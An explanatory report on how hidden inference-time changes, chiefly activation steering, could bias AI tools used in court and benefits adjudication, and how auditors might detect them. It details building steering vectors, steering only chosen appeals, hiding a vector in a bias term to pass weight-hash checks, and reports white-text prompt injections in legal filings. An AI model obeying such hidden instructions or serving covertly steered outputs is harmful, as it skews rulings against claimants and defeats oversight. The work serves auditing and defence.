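# Auditing hidden inference-time modifications of AI used in adjudication

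## How is AI used in legal decisions, and what can be changed after a model is trained?

In adjudication, a court, agency, tribunal or arbitrator decides an individual's legal rights or duties. Adjudicators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, which are programs that produce text a fragment at a time. They usually get the tool from a vendor, a company that supplies it whether or not it trained the underlying model. The tool's answers depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the software around the model. Whoever runs that software can change it at any time.

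An inference-time modification is a change someone makes to how a trained model produces answers while it runs, without changing its weights. One kind, activation steering, changes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector), to push the answers in a chosen direction. A judge or benefits claimant looking at the screen would see nothing unusual. This raises the question of how courts, agencies and regulators could detect such a change in a tool that helps decide cases, or require someone to disclose it.

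### Where AI enters a case

In its most modest use, AI assists the decision-maker. According to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court in England, asks a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot to find internal inconsistencies in his finished judgments. He accepts some of its suggestions and ignores others. He has done the reasoning before he uses the tool, which fits the English judiciary's official position that AI should support judicial decisions and not replace them.

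In August 2026, a South African judge went further and used ChatGPT to help examine a disputed fact. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a case about the repossession of a car, the borrower said that the bank had failed to credit his manual payments. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the borrower's records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and declared the result accurate after checking it. The borrower lost.

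Elsewhere the tool supplies a score or a recommended outcome, which then feeds into the decision. Nevada's employment agency has bought a tool of this kind for appeals over unemployment benefits. Until now a state referee has held a hearing and written the ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that reviews the hearing record and the relevant Nevada law, then drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must approve the draft, and claimants do not have to consent to the tool's use. In March 2026 the agency expected to start within weeks. It had delayed the start over accuracy, because in trials on old appeals the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents. The agency's director said both faults had been fixed.

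The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. As reported, that standard treats all errors alike, whomever they hurt, so a tool could get 100 of 1,000 appeals wrong, all against the claimant, and still pass. The referee's review is the safeguard against this, but it may be weaker than it looks. The agency expects a review to take 10 to 30 minutes, and Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could trust the draft too much.

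A party can also offer AI output as evidence. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute from 2024, an expert witness had used Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages. The judge ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. Police use of AI also generates a lot of material that could become evidence. The FBI's high-impact uses of AI include facial recognition, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, though a match is only an investigative lead until a prosecutor offers it at trial.

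Four legal terms matter for all of these uses. Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when a judge can order a party to hand over information. Due process is the US constitutional guarantee that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, which ordinarily includes notice and a chance to respond. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Vendors may claim trade secrecy when asked how their software works.

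### The federal count

The fullest official count of government AI use comes from the United States, where the White House budget office collects an annual inventory from federal agencies. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. GovExec calculates 105% growth over 2024, but from an unusually low starting figure of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which agrees with other reporting. Part of even that growth comes from changes in reporting, since NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 largely because it began to list research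 projects.

The figure of 445 can overcount the AI tools that decide people's rights. Some of the Veterans Affairs entries are tools such as a call-centre voice bot, and the inventory as a whole includes pilots and retired systems. The figure can also undercount them, because a use is high-impact only if AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that agencies had first presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. Many of those agencies cited the "principal basis" wording. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. An agency with a tool like Nevada's could plausibly argue that the tool is not high-impact because a human signs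 the decision.

Brookings also found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies described the development, so the people able to alter a tool often work outside the agency. It found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information on risk safeguards that the budget office requires.

### From question to answer

Suppose a referee asks an AI tool whether a claimant had good cause to quit a job. The operator's software adds standing instructions (the system prompt) before the question, which users normally do not see. In a step called retrieval, a search component also adds documents such as the statute and some earlier rulings. Someone who wanted different answers could add an instruction to resolve doubts in the employer's favour, or set the search to skip rulings that claimants won.

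The software then splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every list using the weights and the lists for surrounding tokens. The intermediate results are called activations. In activation steering, the serving software adds the steering vector to the activations at one or more layers, and all later layers calculate from the altered numbers.

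After the last layer, the model assigns a score, z, to every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over every token v. If the only two tokens were "eligible", with a score of 2.0, and "ineligible", with a score of 1.5, their probabilities would be about 62% and 38%. Adding 1.0 to the score for "ineligible" would swap the two percentages. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the general case as z′ = z + λs, where s is a score from some outside rule and λ sets how strongly the rule changes the model's scores. Both tokens remain possible, so the tool does not visibly refuse to give either answer.

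Next the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. In the unaltered example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of "eligible" from 62% to 73%. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers without any tampering, which may partly explain what the judge in *Weber* saw. Finally, filters may check the finished text and block or rewrite it.

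Together, these parts make up the served system, which is everything that shapes the answer a user receives. They differ greatly in what readable records they leave. In the table below, the entries for instructions, retrieval, activations, token probabilities and retraining follow Camargo's comparison, and the rest are based on how the parts work.

| Point of change | What someone alters | Text that could turn up later |
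|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Directions placed ahead of the user's question | The instructions themselves, through logs, leaks or users who coax the model into repeating them |
| Retrieval | Which documents reach the model | The documents it received, but no sign of those left out |
| Activations | Numbers inside the model as it runs | None in the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Scores just before the draw | None in the prompt |
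| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings | None in the prompt |
| Filters | The finished answer | The original answer, if the operator keeps it |
| Retraining | The weights | None in the prompt |
| A party's filing | The case documents | The hidden words, in the filing itself |

Steering a model can leave evidence even when the prompt is empty, because the steering vector has to be stored in a file or in memory, and code has to add it to the model's activations. An investigator would need access to the machine or its records to find that evidence, because the conversation transcript will not help.

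The table includes retraining for contrast. Like steering, retraining leaves no words in the prompt, but it changes the weights, so a hash of the weights file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) would no longer match. A steered model runs on the original file, so an auditor who checked only the weights would miss the steering.

### Instructions hidden in a filing

Most of the publicity about manipulating legal AI concerns the last row of the table. In Connecticut in 2026, a man suing a medical practice without a lawyer scattered instructions through a filing in white, 3-point type, telling any AI model to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a member of the court's staff noticed odd white space on the page. The court used no AI to process documents, so the trick could not have worked there, but the judge still sanctioned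 him because "what is said to influence a decision is said openly, on the record".

A labour court in northern Brazil had a tool called Galileu, which processes case files and helps judges draft rulings. According to 张 (2026), in *AI“隐形欺诈”挑战司法程序*, the tool flagged instructions written in white text on a white background in a claim filed by a worker's lawyer. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports a fine of $16,000.

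Under the judge's principle, secretly steering an AI tool would be just as wrong as hiding text in a document, but the two have to be investigated differently. A litigant who hides text works from outside the system and has to submit the evidence to the court, where the other side can download and search it. Someone who alters the served system doesn't have to submit anything, so the case file may contain no sign of the change.

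### Who could make a change, and why

Who can access each part of the system depends on where the model runs. If an agency uses a model over the internet, it only sends and receives text, and only the company hosting the model can access the activations. If a vendor or agency downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines, its engineers can alter any part of it. In Nevada, the state controls the encryption keys, which protects claimants' data but does not let the state see what happens inside the model. An intruder who breaks into the machines running the model has whatever access the break-in provides, and an employee acting alone has whatever access the job provides.

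Many of the reasons for modifying a model after training are innocent. Researchers developed these methods to make models safer, more truthful and less abusive. Camargo's best example of a production use is watermarking, in which the software slightly favours certain tokens so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-made. An agency might also want to adjust a live tool for reasons it would defend in public. Nevada's description of its project, in NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists more consistent application of the law among its aims, and a steering vector that reduced erratic drafts could serve that aim. But a vendor could use the same technique to reduce what an agency pays in benefits, or to favour a type of litigant that includes the vendor's other customers. An investigator who found a modification would therefore still have to find out how it affects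 rulings and who knew about it.

Live AI systems are sometimes changed without authorisation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For some hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) found that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The company reversed the change and promised new checks on its employees. It had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident that February, according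 to The Decoder (2025), and Grok's instructions have since appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

This runtime change altered instructions rather than activations, and it had nothing to do with adjudication. It is still relevant because a single person got past internal review at a major AI company and changed what the public received.

As of early December 2026, no public report describes hidden activation steering in a tool that a court or agency uses. Camargo, who argues that undisclosed steering is feasible, says he has not shown that any major provider is doing it for political or commercial ends. It is hard to say how reassuring this is. The hidden instructions in Connecticut and Brazil were discovered because there was text to find, and the change to Grok was noticed because its answers were absurd. Slight steering in close benefits appeals would leave no such text and produce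 no absurd answers.

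## How does activation steering work, and how far can it move a legal judgment?

To steer a model, an engineer needs access to its activations and a few dozen examples of the behaviour to encourage. Suppose the engineer wants a benefits tool to deny more claims. The engineer collects 50 short texts that resolve doubts against the claimant and 50 that resolve them in the claimant's favour, runs all 100 through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Each text produces a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). The engineer averages the lists within each set and subtracts one average from the other:

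v = (mean activations for "deny" texts) − (mean activations for "grant" texts)

The result, v, is the steering vector. The subtraction mostly cancels out what both sets share, such as legal vocabulary, so v roughly captures how the model's activations differ between denying and granting. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built vectors this way for 150 concepts, with 50 synthetic examples on each side.

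When the tool runs, the serving software takes the activations h at the chosen layer and replaces them with

h′ = h + αv

The number α (alpha) sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes toward granting, and α = 0 turns the steering off, which provides a baseline for comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the researchers added the vector at every token in layer 40, about halfway through the network. They had the model always choose its most probable token, so that any difference between two outputs came from α alone. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering in themselves, instead describes adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Engineers mostly find a good strength by trial and error.

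### Where the method came from

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a search for a vector that makes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduce a given sentence. The vector is added to the model's activations, and the weights stay unchanged. Most current methods descend from work in 2023 and 2024. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. To make the model more truthful, they then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in the truthful direction each time it produced a token. On 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Finding the directions took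 only a few hundred examples.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the subtraction technique to two other methods. Activation Addition (2023) takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition (2024) averages over many examples, which makes the vector more robust.

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a steered version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model for about a day. Engineers had amplified an internal feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing unrelated conversations back to the bridge, which made the change about as obvious as the one to Grok.

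### Steering by feature, and steering only some cases

Anthropic had found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a catalogue that may hold 65,536 of them. People can recognise what many of these features respond to. Someone who has the catalogue can steer with the direction of a single feature, without using the contrasting texts. Developers have published such catalogues for some open models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

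Steering can also depend on the input. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) describes computing a separate vector for each category of unsafe content and retrieving the relevant one while the model runs. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) sets the steering strength separately for each input, in experiments that switch a model from one language to another. Neither paper concerns law, but a vendor could use the same approach to build a benefits tool that steers the model only on appeals involving a certain employer. An auditor who tested only other appeals would be testing an unsteered model.

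### Why close cases move most

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a tool must choose between "grant" and "deny". The log-odds of "grant", L, are the model's score for "grant" minus its score for "deny", and the chance of "grant" is 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). Suppose someone then adds a steering vector that lowers L by 0.8 in every case.

| Case | Log-odds before | Chance of "grant" before | Log-odds after | Chance of "grant" after |
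|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.4 | 60% | −0.4 | 40% |
| Clear | 3.0 | 95% | 2.2 | 90% |

The steering would remove about 200 grants in 1,000 close cases and about 50 in 1,000 clear ones. If the software always picks the most probable token, all the close cases flip to "deny" and none of the clear ones do. The claimants who lose are then the ones whose denials look most defensible, since a reasonable referee could have decided either way.

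Some evidence suggests that steering shifts log-odds by a roughly constant amount. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical model in which steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the input, and examples in the prompt add their own amount. The model was tested on yes-or-no questions about whether a language model would make various statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out data. Because the two effects add up, a small increase in either can change the behaviour abruptly when its probability is near 50%.

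Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, also found that log-odds change nearly linearly with steering strength when the strength is low, but that the effect flattens out at higher strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same linear relationship for a simplified model, in which steering at strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. M reflects how much more the positive examples favour that token than the negative ones do.

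None of this work involved legal cases. In a real tool the effect would probably vary from case to case, so the constant 0.8 is best treated as an average. An investigator with access to the model could measure the effect directly by running the same case with and without the vector and comparing the scores, which is how *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures effect size.

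### The same change can sit in the weights file

Inside a layer, the model repeatedly performs a calculation of the form Wh + b. W is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers called the bias term, which has nothing to do with prejudice. Steering at that point adds αv, and simple algebra gives

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

As Xu, Wu and colleagues point out, a steering vector is therefore equivalent to a changed bias term. Someone who can edit the weights file could replace b with b + αv, delete the steering code, and get the same answers apart from rounding. In Llama-3.1-8B, this would mean setting 4,096 numbers in a model that has 8 billion. Llama and many other current models have no bias term at these steps, so the person would have to add one, which also changes the file.

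The equivalence is exact only when the software adds the same vector at every token. A fixed bias term can't reproduce steering that applies only to some appeals or only to the last token. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximate equivalence for weight changes in general, which holds for small changes and may fail for large ones. In its experiments, trained steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full retraining while adjusting only 0.04% as many parameters.

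An auditor therefore needs to check both the weights file and the running code. Comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted original would expose an edited bias term but not steering in the code, and inspecting the code alone would miss the edited bias term. Testing the tool's answers can't distinguish the two methods, because both produce the same answers. A vendor who steers through the code could also truthfully say that nobody has touched the model's weights.

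### Moving a moral verdict

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tried to change whether a model treats conduct as acceptable or wrong. They built 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". For each pair, they calculated the difference in activations, added it at the last token in ten layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured how the scores changed for words like "acceptable" and "wrong". At the most effective steering strength, the number of permissive answers rose from 253 to 278. Answers to neutral prompts, such as those about the weather, did not change.

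The headline figures make the method look more effective than it is. Only 57 of the 284 shifts (20.1%) were larger than the threshold that Liga and Yu had set using neutral prompts. They also chose the steering strength using the same sentences on which they reported results, which they acknowledge can inflate the result. The meaning of the 278 figure is unclear, because the paper also gives it as the number of pairs whose scores moved at all in the permissive direction. More importantly for adjudication, each pair had its own vector. The experiment didn't test whether one vector could work across thousands of different appeals, which is what a vendor would need.

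A second test by Liga and Yu suggests that steering can work with small changes. In each of two late layers, they changed only the five numbers that differed most within each pair. By their count, this moved all 284 pairs, and reversing the sign moved them all back, though they had halved the threshold for success.

### Moving a score

In AI research, an "LLM judge" is usually a model that grades text, such as another model's answers, so most papers about biased LLM judges are not about courts. One of them is still useful here because it measures how far steering can move a numerical score.

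In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven of these graders, which scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. When the researchers attached irrelevant negative cues, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, all seven gave lower scores, with average drops of 0.36 to 0.94 points. They then worked out how each type of cue changed the activations in Llama-3.1-8B, and added that change to the activations for answers without cues.

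Steering moved the scores by 0.85 to 3.43 points, depending on the cue. Random vectors of the same size moved them by only 0.14 to 0.31 points on average, so the effect depended largely on the vector's direction. More than 93% of responses were still valid scores. For the note about unhappy reviewers, steering moved scores by 3.43 points, compared with 1.66 for the written note and 2.18 for the strongest wording the researchers found. Steering also changed the ranking of the answers, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to 0.58.

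A tool that rates claimants' credibility or ranks appeals by merit does a similar job to these graders. But the questions came from benchmarks in areas like mathematics, science and common sense, and the steering figures come from one small model.

### Steering as an audit tool

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used steering to look for bias that ordinary tests miss. They simulated decisions in criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In the trial task, the model must convict or acquit a defendant based only on a transcript of something the defendant said, in either African American or white mainstream English.

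An outside test compares conviction rates for the two dialects, or for defendants whose race is stated in the prompt. The steering test pushes the activations along a direction associated with race and measures how much the conviction rate changes. Before pushing, the software removes whatever the input already contributes along that direction, so every case starts from the same neutral point. The table gives percentages, and a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. The two steering columns use vectors from different collections of text.

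| Model | Outside test: dialect | Outside test: race stated | Steering: dialect vector | Steering: identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Saul-7B, the only one of the four models built for legal text, looks the most sensitive to race. But its result drops from nearly 20% with one vector to under 5% with the other, probably because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales. I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

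The direction is more consistent, since all eight steering results are positive. For admissions and medical diagnosis, both kinds of test found little bias in most models, which suggests that steering doesn't automatically create a gap.

These scores measure how much a model's verdicts depend on race when someone steers its internal representation of race. Saul-7B's score does not mean that it convicts Black defendants 20% more often in normal use. Anyone who controls the serving software could steer the model this way, and in all four models, steering toward the Black end of the representation raised conviction rates for speakers of both dialects.

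In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found a similar gap between outputs and internals in mortgage decisions. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of synthetic applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of those with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, so it would pass an ordinary fairness test. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups and added it to the model's activations as it processed 32 approved applications with White names. Steering the middle layers at the highest strength turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. Steering turned hardly any denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, applications with Black names flipped most easily.

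The highest steering strength was 40 times the average difference between the groups. That difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the steering vector was large, at roughly 40% of their size. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group, and these flipped far fewer decisions. But those vectors were also much smaller, so the control doesn't fully separate the effect of race from the effect of vector size. The equal-sized random vectors in *Inside the Unfair Judge* are a better control.

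Tripathy and Buckmann also created a racial gap through the weights. They trained an add-on of 5,888 numbers for the 12-billion-parameter model, and the computing cost less than a dollar.

### Finding legal concepts to steer

Race and moral approval are broad targets, so someone who wanted to influence a particular kind of lawsuit might prefer to steer a legal concept. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for such concepts inside three small models. They used a catalogue of 26 factors, which are typical facts that favour one side in a US trade-secret dispute, such as the plaintiff having taken no security measures.

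Zhang and Ashley ran thousands of short synthetic passages through the models and trained classifiers to detect each factor from the activations. The classifiers were almost perfect for all 26 factors. Even a single sparse-autoencoder feature scored between 0.86 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In principle, someone could weaken every plaintiff's case by turning up the feature for "no security measures".

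Zhang and Ashley read the activations but did not steer them, so it is unknown whether that would work. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs also did almost perfectly, which suggests the features may respond to wording more than to legal meaning. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator both that a product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had reverse-engineered it. Steering with that feature could blur a distinction that might decide a case.

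### What limits steering

Most steering attempts fail. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models and counted a success when the answer was coherent and showed the intended concept. About 11% to 23% succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering had no visible effect and strong steering produced incoherent text. The range of strengths that worked lay in between and varied greatly by concept. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, a larger difference between the contrasting examples did not predict better steering, so an engineer can't easily tell in advance which vectors will work.

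Fan and colleagues' averages include many strengths that were too low or too high, so they matter less if a vendor searches for a good strength and uses only that. The search in *Inside the Unfair Judge* took roughly 100 runs of the model for each combination of layer, vector and cue. Shifting a model's choice between two words may also be easier than making it write in a new persona, the kind of task Fan and colleagues often set.

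Strong steering is limited by the damage it does to the writing. Xu, Wu and colleagues measured the model's ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer separately from its preference for a concept. That ability was highest with little or no steering and declined as the steering grew stronger. Li and colleagues saw a related trade-off, in which stronger steering toward truthfulness made the model less helpful. A referee might well notice a draft from a heavily steered tool, but the small shift in the worked example could leave the writing looking normal.

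Investigators can also misjudge what a vector does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors for a task with other vectors of the same size. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, while the effects of the others ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, three vectors meant for other purposes worked at least as well as the intended one. When the researchers kept the task the same but swapped the output labels, the unsteered models adapted, but the steering effect did not reverse. A vector that seems to favour denial might therefore only favour the word "deny", or the letter that stands for it on a form. An investigator who finds a vector file named "deny" would have to run cases through the tool to learn which way the vector pushes them.

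None of these experiments used real case files. In the experiments on moral verdicts, scores, trials and mortgages, the steered models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial systems, and they read sentence fragments, short passages or invented applications. Most of the decisions were a single word, letter or score. A tool like Nevada's reads a hearing record and drafts a full ruling, and a vector could act on every token of that draft. The vector's effect could build up over a long draft, or strong evidence in the record could outweigh it, but these studies did not measure either possibility.

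## Can steering be detected by testing the tool from outside?

An outside test uses only a tool's inputs and outputs. It can show that the tool's answers differ from those of the declared model, but it can't show that steering caused the difference. Camargo proves this with a short argument about token probabilities.

Let P(w) be the probability that the base model gives to token w in some context. Let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that the operator would prefer, provided Q uses only tokens that are possible under P. The operator adds this amount to each token's score:

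λs(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

Adding a number to a token's score multiplies its probability by the exponential of that number, before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The new probability is therefore proportional to

P(w) × exp(log(Q(w) / P(w))) = P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

Q already sums to one, so the tool now produces exactly Q. A second tool could have different weights that produce Q without any added scores. Any given answer is equally likely from either tool, so an auditor cannot tell them apart, however many questions they ask.

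In the earlier example, a change to the scores swapped the 62% chance of "eligible" with the 38% chance of "ineligible". A retrained model could give the same swapped percentages without that change, so even an auditor who saw the exact probabilities could not use them to tell the two apart.

Camargo's proof covers changes to token probabilities, and he extends it to activation steering only "conceptually". But the result also holds for steering that adds the same vector at every token, because this is equivalent to editing a bias term in the model.

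Outside tests can help an auditor determine whether the tool's behaviour has changed, but not which part of the served system changed it. To find the cause, the auditor needs further evidence, such as a replay check on a trusted copy or an attestation from the hardware.

### Comparing the tool with a trusted copy

The most direct outside test is to put the same questions to the tool and to a trusted copy of the declared model and settings. Comparing single answers doesn't work, even with random sampling switched off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because calculations vary slightly across hardware and software.

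A two-sample test compares collections of answers instead. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both the tool and the reference system. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which the tokens match. If the systems are the same, an answer from the tool should match the reference answers about as well as it matches the tool's other answers. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and see how often a gap that large appears.

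With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking and compression, in which a company stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected retraining on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia, which suggests that a change made for one purpose can affect answers on other subjects.

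Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the online access points through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had released, and some differed from them as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers.

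The result shows that undisclosed differences between the advertised model and the served one are common, but compression or a software error could cause them without anyone steering the answers.

Cai and colleagues found that the same test was much weaker in harder conditions. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to recognise compressed models from their writing, but these did no better than chance.

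*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the tool. The auditor puts each of 100 prompts to the tool once and to the reference system 100 times. Software scores each answer by how far down its words fall on the reference model's list of likely tokens, then ranks the tool's answer among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If the two systems are the same, the tool's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so about ten of its 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. A clear excess at either end is evidence of a change.

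The researchers averaged the test's power over the full range from no altered answers to all of them. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for heavy (4-bit) compression, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for lighter (8-bit) compression. This test, too, can therefore miss a faint change.

This design suits adjudication better than one that needs repeated answers, because a real appeal normally goes through the tool once. But it requires a local copy of the declared model, so it works only when the weights are available. If a vendor keeps its weights private, an auditor would have to rely on a reference system that the vendor supplies and runs.

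### Comparing the tool with its own past

An auditor without a reference copy can check whether the tool has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the researchers average them over repeated requests and test whether the averages have changed.

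The method detected changes as small as one step of retraining, and hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

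The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so an auditor watching one tool might get an alarm about once a year, and most alarms could come from routine maintenance. Availability also limits this method, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned log-probabilities.

A later method by some of the same researchers needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", short prompts on which the model's two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the tool should always choose the most probable token, but tiny differences in calculation make it alternate between the two. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Border inputs are sensitive to small changes because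 two outcomes are nearly tied, which is also why close appeals are vulnerable to steering.

The method scored 0.9 on a benchmark of small changes to the weights, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. It cost about $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring, the researchers detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One company confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected a model's users to a different model.

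Both methods have serious gaps when used in adjudication. If the vendor steered the tool from its first day, the earlier answers would be steered too, so no change would appear. Prompts like "x" would also miss steering that applies only to certain appeals, and a tool that accepts only case files may not let an auditor send such prompts.

### Identifying the model

Fingerprinting is a way to identify which model is answering. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o spread its answers over several numbers. Bruckner collected 165 models' one-word answers to ten such tasks in four languages, for less than $35 in total.

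To check a tool's claimed identity, the auditor compares its pattern of answers with one from a trusted source. With the threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the check wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. The error rate was 10.6% with only eight of the 40 task-language combinations (about 120 questions). Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies that were supposed to be serving the same model. In ten pairs, the two companies' answers differed more than those from the most similar 5% of pairs of different models.

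Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose adding a fingerprint to the short summary of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before the service launches, an auditor trains a small add-on that makes these summaries favour a secret set of words for each model. The auditor can later check whether a summary favours the right words, without access to the vendor's machines. The method doesn't certify the answer, because a separate process may have produced the summary.

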